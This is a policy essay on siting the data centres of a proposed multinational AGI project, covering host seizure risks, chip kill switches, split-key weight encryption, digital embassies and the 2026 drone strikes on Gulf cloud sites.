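Iran helped fund a uranium enrichment plant in southern France but never received any enriched uranium from it. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion towards the plant, which was run by the multinational company Eurodif, and took an indirect stake of about 10%. Relations between Iran and France broke down after the 1979 revolution, and the two governments settled the debt in 1991.

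Friendly democracies can act in a similar way. In autumn 2025 the Netherlands, one of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, issued an order under a 1952 law that let the government block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. The government feared that the owner would move technology abroad. Beijing responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in China. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

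Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) raises similar worries about American sites abroad. A host government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. If much of a country's AI industry comes to depend on foreign sites, the hosts can also use that dependence as leverage in unrelated disputes, and moving out would be expensive. This is the first paper in a series, so it describes the risks without estimating how likely they are. It focuses on risks to the United States, but a Dutch minister would have the same worries about a site in Texas.

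Forethought proposes putting half of its project's compute in the United States, where electricity is generally cheaper than in the other founding countries. This would also make the project more attractive to the US government. The companies it suggests as contractors (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are all American or American-owned. The United States would therefore have half the compute and its power supply on its territory, and probably the contractor too, as well as 52% of the equity. Forethought acknowledges the risk that the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI.

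Half the chips might well be enough. Forethought's planned runs are three or ten times the usual size, so half the compute they need would still support runs 1.5 to 5 times the usual size.

Belfield would go further and put all the project's clusters in the United States, with American security agencies guarding them. He expects the US government to make the decisions, while allies could object or withdraw. But a member that withdrew would have to leave its chips there, which makes a threat to withdraw less convincing.

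### Spreading the sites

Putting sites in several countries prevents any one host from seizing everything. It also gives each host something to lose, as the Dutch found when China retaliated. If the other eight founders equally divided the second half of the compute in Forethought's plan, each would host about 6% of the total.

Forethought's draft treaty doesn't guarantee that the compute would be spread across several countries. It puts 50% on US territory and 50% on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". Since the United States is a founding member, the text would literally allow all the compute to be on US territory. This is presumably a slip, but even if the second half is meant for other founding members, one of them could host all of it.

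Belfield says that a cluster spread over many sites would be less efficient and harder to secure, and that members would find it harder to show that nobody was secretly training a model. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out. With the same slowdown, a three-month run would take between five and seven months. Members could avoid the delay by training at one site and running finished models at the others, but the host of the training site would then be the first to hold every new model.

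### Switches, split keys and approvals

A kill switch would let members who can't enter a building stop the machines inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which each chip contains thousands of small security circuits that periodically need a new cryptographic licence. When the licence runs out, the circuits stop the chip from working, so the other members would only have to stop renewing it. Ten thousand of these circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. In a milder version, an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. A seized site the size of Colossus 2 would then have the computing power of about 15,000 H100s.

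Forethought would protect the model itself by encrypting its weights and giving each of the nine founders a part, "if technically feasible", so that six would have to agree to unlock them.

Members of a shared facility could encrypt the model's weights with a single key and divide the key among themselves, using a well-established method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To require two members, the designer makes the key the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and gives each member a different point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two members can work out the key, but one can't. To require six members, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to determine. This protects the model in storage, but members have to unlock it on a machine to use it, so it still matters who hosts that machine.

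With multi-party approval, the chips would start a large training run only after all the required governments had signed it electronically. Belfield compares this to distributing a veto. A host that seized the building couldn't use the chips to train a more powerful model of its own. The members would have to agree in advance what happens if a government doesn't reply, which Ansari lists as an open question.

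Location checks are meant to show whether chips have left the site. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The checks would help if a member tried to move its chips abroad, but they wouldn't reveal that a host had seized a site and left the chips in place.

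Another proposal is to limit how fast chips can exchange data outside an approved group, to stop a government from combining chips from several places into a cluster large enough for frontier training. One version sets the limit at 1 gigabyte a second, while an H100 can exchange up to 900 with its neighbours.

Most of these safeguards would make a seizure less rewarding. In the earlier example, Belmora could gain 60 by seizing the facility, while the agreement was worth only 53 to it. If the chips stopped working and the model weights stayed locked, Belmora would gain only the buildings and equipment, which might be worth 5, and would do better to stay in the agreement.

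### Six keys out of nine

If six of the nine founders must agree to unlock the weights, any four can keep them locked by refusing. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could therefore block the other five founders, which are the Five Eyes countries. The Five Eyes could also block those four, but would need at least one of them to agree to unlock the weights.

This rule restrains the United States much more than the voting rules do. The United States would hold over half the equity but only one of the nine parts of the key, so it would need five other founders to unlock the weights. Six of the other eight could unlock them without it. Those six would have no right under the treaty to deploy the model, because they couldn't reach two thirds of the votes, but they could still run it on their own half of the compute. American negotiators would presumably object to this.

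A divided key can also get lost. If three founders left the project or lost their parts, the remaining six would all have to agree, so each would have a veto. If a fourth part went missing, nobody could unlock the model again.

Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all the founding members access to the kill switches, but doesn't specify whether one leader could act alone. If so, this would be excellent protection against seizure, but it would also let any founder blackmail the others by threatening to stop everything. If a site has $26 billion worth of chips, as New Carlisle might, and they last four years, each idle day costs about $18 million. A founder with 2% of the equity could threaten a week's stoppage, costing about $125 million, to get its way in an unrelated trade dispute.

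Requiring more founders to act together reduces this danger but makes it harder to respond to a real seizure. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2% chance each year of trying to stop the machines for a bad reason, such as blackmail, a mistake or a coup. Suppose that if the United States seized its sites, each of the other eight would have a 50% chance of being willing to use the switch. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

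| Founders needed to stop the machines | Chance of a wrongful stop each year | Chance that the others stop an American seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 64% |

On these invented figures, requiring two founders to agree would prevent more than nine in ten wrongful stops and lose very little protection. But the founders wouldn't decide independently. The US government would probably pressure all its allies at once, so the last column is too optimistic. A switch that pauses the chips would also be less useful to a blackmailer than one that destroys them.

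The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix includes neither the kill switches nor the split weights, so a government that signed it would have to rely on votes to stop another member from taking control.

### What members could install today

In April 2026, Ansari rated how ready 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI were for use. The four possible ratings were usable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, and speculative. The table gives the ratings that matter most for a shared facility.

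| Safeguard | Readiness |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Limits on cluster size, set by equipment outside the chips | Near-term |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires research and development |
| Disabling chips remotely | Requires research and development, and politically speculative |
| Limits on links, built into chips | Speculative |
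| Multi-party approval of training runs | Speculative, with no prototype |

These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. Splitting weights between countries isn't one of the 20 mechanisms.

Some of the components already exist. The H100 has a protected area that can prove which software the chip is running, though Ansari reports that it didn't yet work across many chips at once. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, which resembles the scheme for slowing down unlicensed chips. But nobody had manufactured either of the two main governance hardware designs that Ansari discusses, or tested them against physical attack.

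Ansari cites an estimate that developing such features would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work had started in April 2026, enough chips would have them some time between late 2031 and 2034. Chips installed in a shared facility now would probably wear out before then.

It also matters who issues the licences. Ansari expects importing countries to resist a system that lets the few chip-producing countries, chiefly the United States, switch off importers' machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, can't shut down a reactor remotely. If an American company issued the licences, it would control a kill switch meant to restrain the United States. One design would avoid this by requiring approval from all or most of a chosen group of governments.

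Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves evidence. This is a sensible standard for a shared facility, because if inspectors found a broken seal, the other members could stop sending money, spare parts and new chips. For the next few years, members would have to depend mainly on inspectors, like those at the monitored clusters in MIRI's draft, and on having some of the sites in their own countries.

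### Digital embassies

Members could also ask the host to give up some of its legal powers over the site, as Estonia did with Luxembourg in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg so that the state could keep working if an invasion or cyberattack disabled its computers at home. Under the agreement, Luxembourg's officials can't enter the Estonian server room without permission, and its authorities can't search or confiscate what is inside. This arrangement is often called a "digital embassy", but it needed a separate agreement because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations wasn't written to cover server rooms.

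The World Economic Forum issued a framework for digital embassies in 2026. It could save governments some drafting, but a digital embassy's immunity has to come from an agreement with the host country.

Immunity can protect the site from searches, confiscation and court orders, but not from a power cut or a missile attack by another country. It also doesn't necessarily protect the people who run the machines. Under the Vienna Convention, embassy staff who are citizens of the host country have much less protection than foreign diplomats. A company operating the site remains subject to its own country's laws, so an American cloud provider in Luxembourg would still have to obey American courts.

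Estonia was mainly worried about Russia and chose a host it trusted, but in Forethought's plan the host itself is the danger, and immunity works only if the host respects it. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president, although the Vienna Convention clearly forbids this. Mexico broke off relations and went to the International Court of Justice, but the police already had him. A government about to gain control of AGI would have a far stronger motive to violate immunity, and could expect to be too powerful to punish by the time a court ruled.

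Immunity might even make cheating easier. If each member had its own inviolable hall, it could train a model there without declaring it and lawfully refuse inspectors entry. The agreement would therefore have to keep out the host country's police but guarantee entry to the facility's own inspectors.

### Drones over the Gulf

A shared facility also needs protection from countries that don't belong to it. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but these were designed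 to keep out intruders.

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a prolonged recovery. On 15 September AWS announced that it couldn't recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. In July Iran had claimed a further attack, with cruise missiles, on Amazon's main site in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

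AWS's sites were too close together. It divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 km of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. AWS admitted that the damage was more than its system was designed to withstand. In response, the Emirates reconsidered its plans for a large AI campus. It may disperse the buildings, put some underground and make them blast-resistant, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

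These were ordinary cloud sites. A frontier training site would be a more valuable target, and it is hard to hide. Brookings points out that an attacker can disable a large cluster without destroying the chips, by hitting its cooling system, transformers or generators. Reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences help, but they are expensive and may not stop repeated waves of cheap drones. Brookings also says that no agreement with a host can guarantee the machines' physical safety.

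### Would shared ownership deter an attack?

An attack on a shared facility would damage the property of several countries, which might make an enemy hesitate. Belfield argues that a rival might strike a national AI project because it feared a surprise attack, but would have less to fear from a joint project, since one leader would find it hard to bring all the allies into a secret plan. The members could also share some of their safety tests with the rival to reassure it. Forethought imagines other countries threatening to strike American data centres if the United States built AGI alone. Giving those countries a stake in the project would remove much of their motive.

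The Gulf strikes suggest that partners can also attract attacks. According to Help Net Security, Iran targeted Gulf states that hosted American bases. Brookings reports that Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. A country that hosts a shared facility could become a target because of another member's war. The risk would be greater if members' armed forces used the facility, which is a practical reason for a military-use ban that outsiders can check.

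Spreading the compute across more sites makes it more likely that at least one will be hit, but each hit does less damage. If every site has a 2% chance of being hit each year, a project with one site has a 2% chance of losing all its compute. With nine equal sites at independent risk, it has a 17% chance of losing at least one, but each loss takes only a ninth of the compute. The average loss is the same. Nine sites are safer for running finished models, because if one is lost the other eight can keep working. A training run that used all nine might have to stop whenever one went down.

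Shared ownership probably works best as a deterrent against a country that wants to stay on good terms with some of the owners. China trades heavily with all nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal and would have a lot to lose. Iran was already at war with the United States, and the threat of American retaliation didn't protect the sites in the Gulf.

Owning part of a data centre doesn't oblige a country to defend it, either. NATO's mutual-defence clause covers members' territory and forces within a defined area, but not property they own elsewhere. The founders could promise in their own treaty to defend the data centres, but then New Zealand, for example, might have to go to war over one in South Korea.
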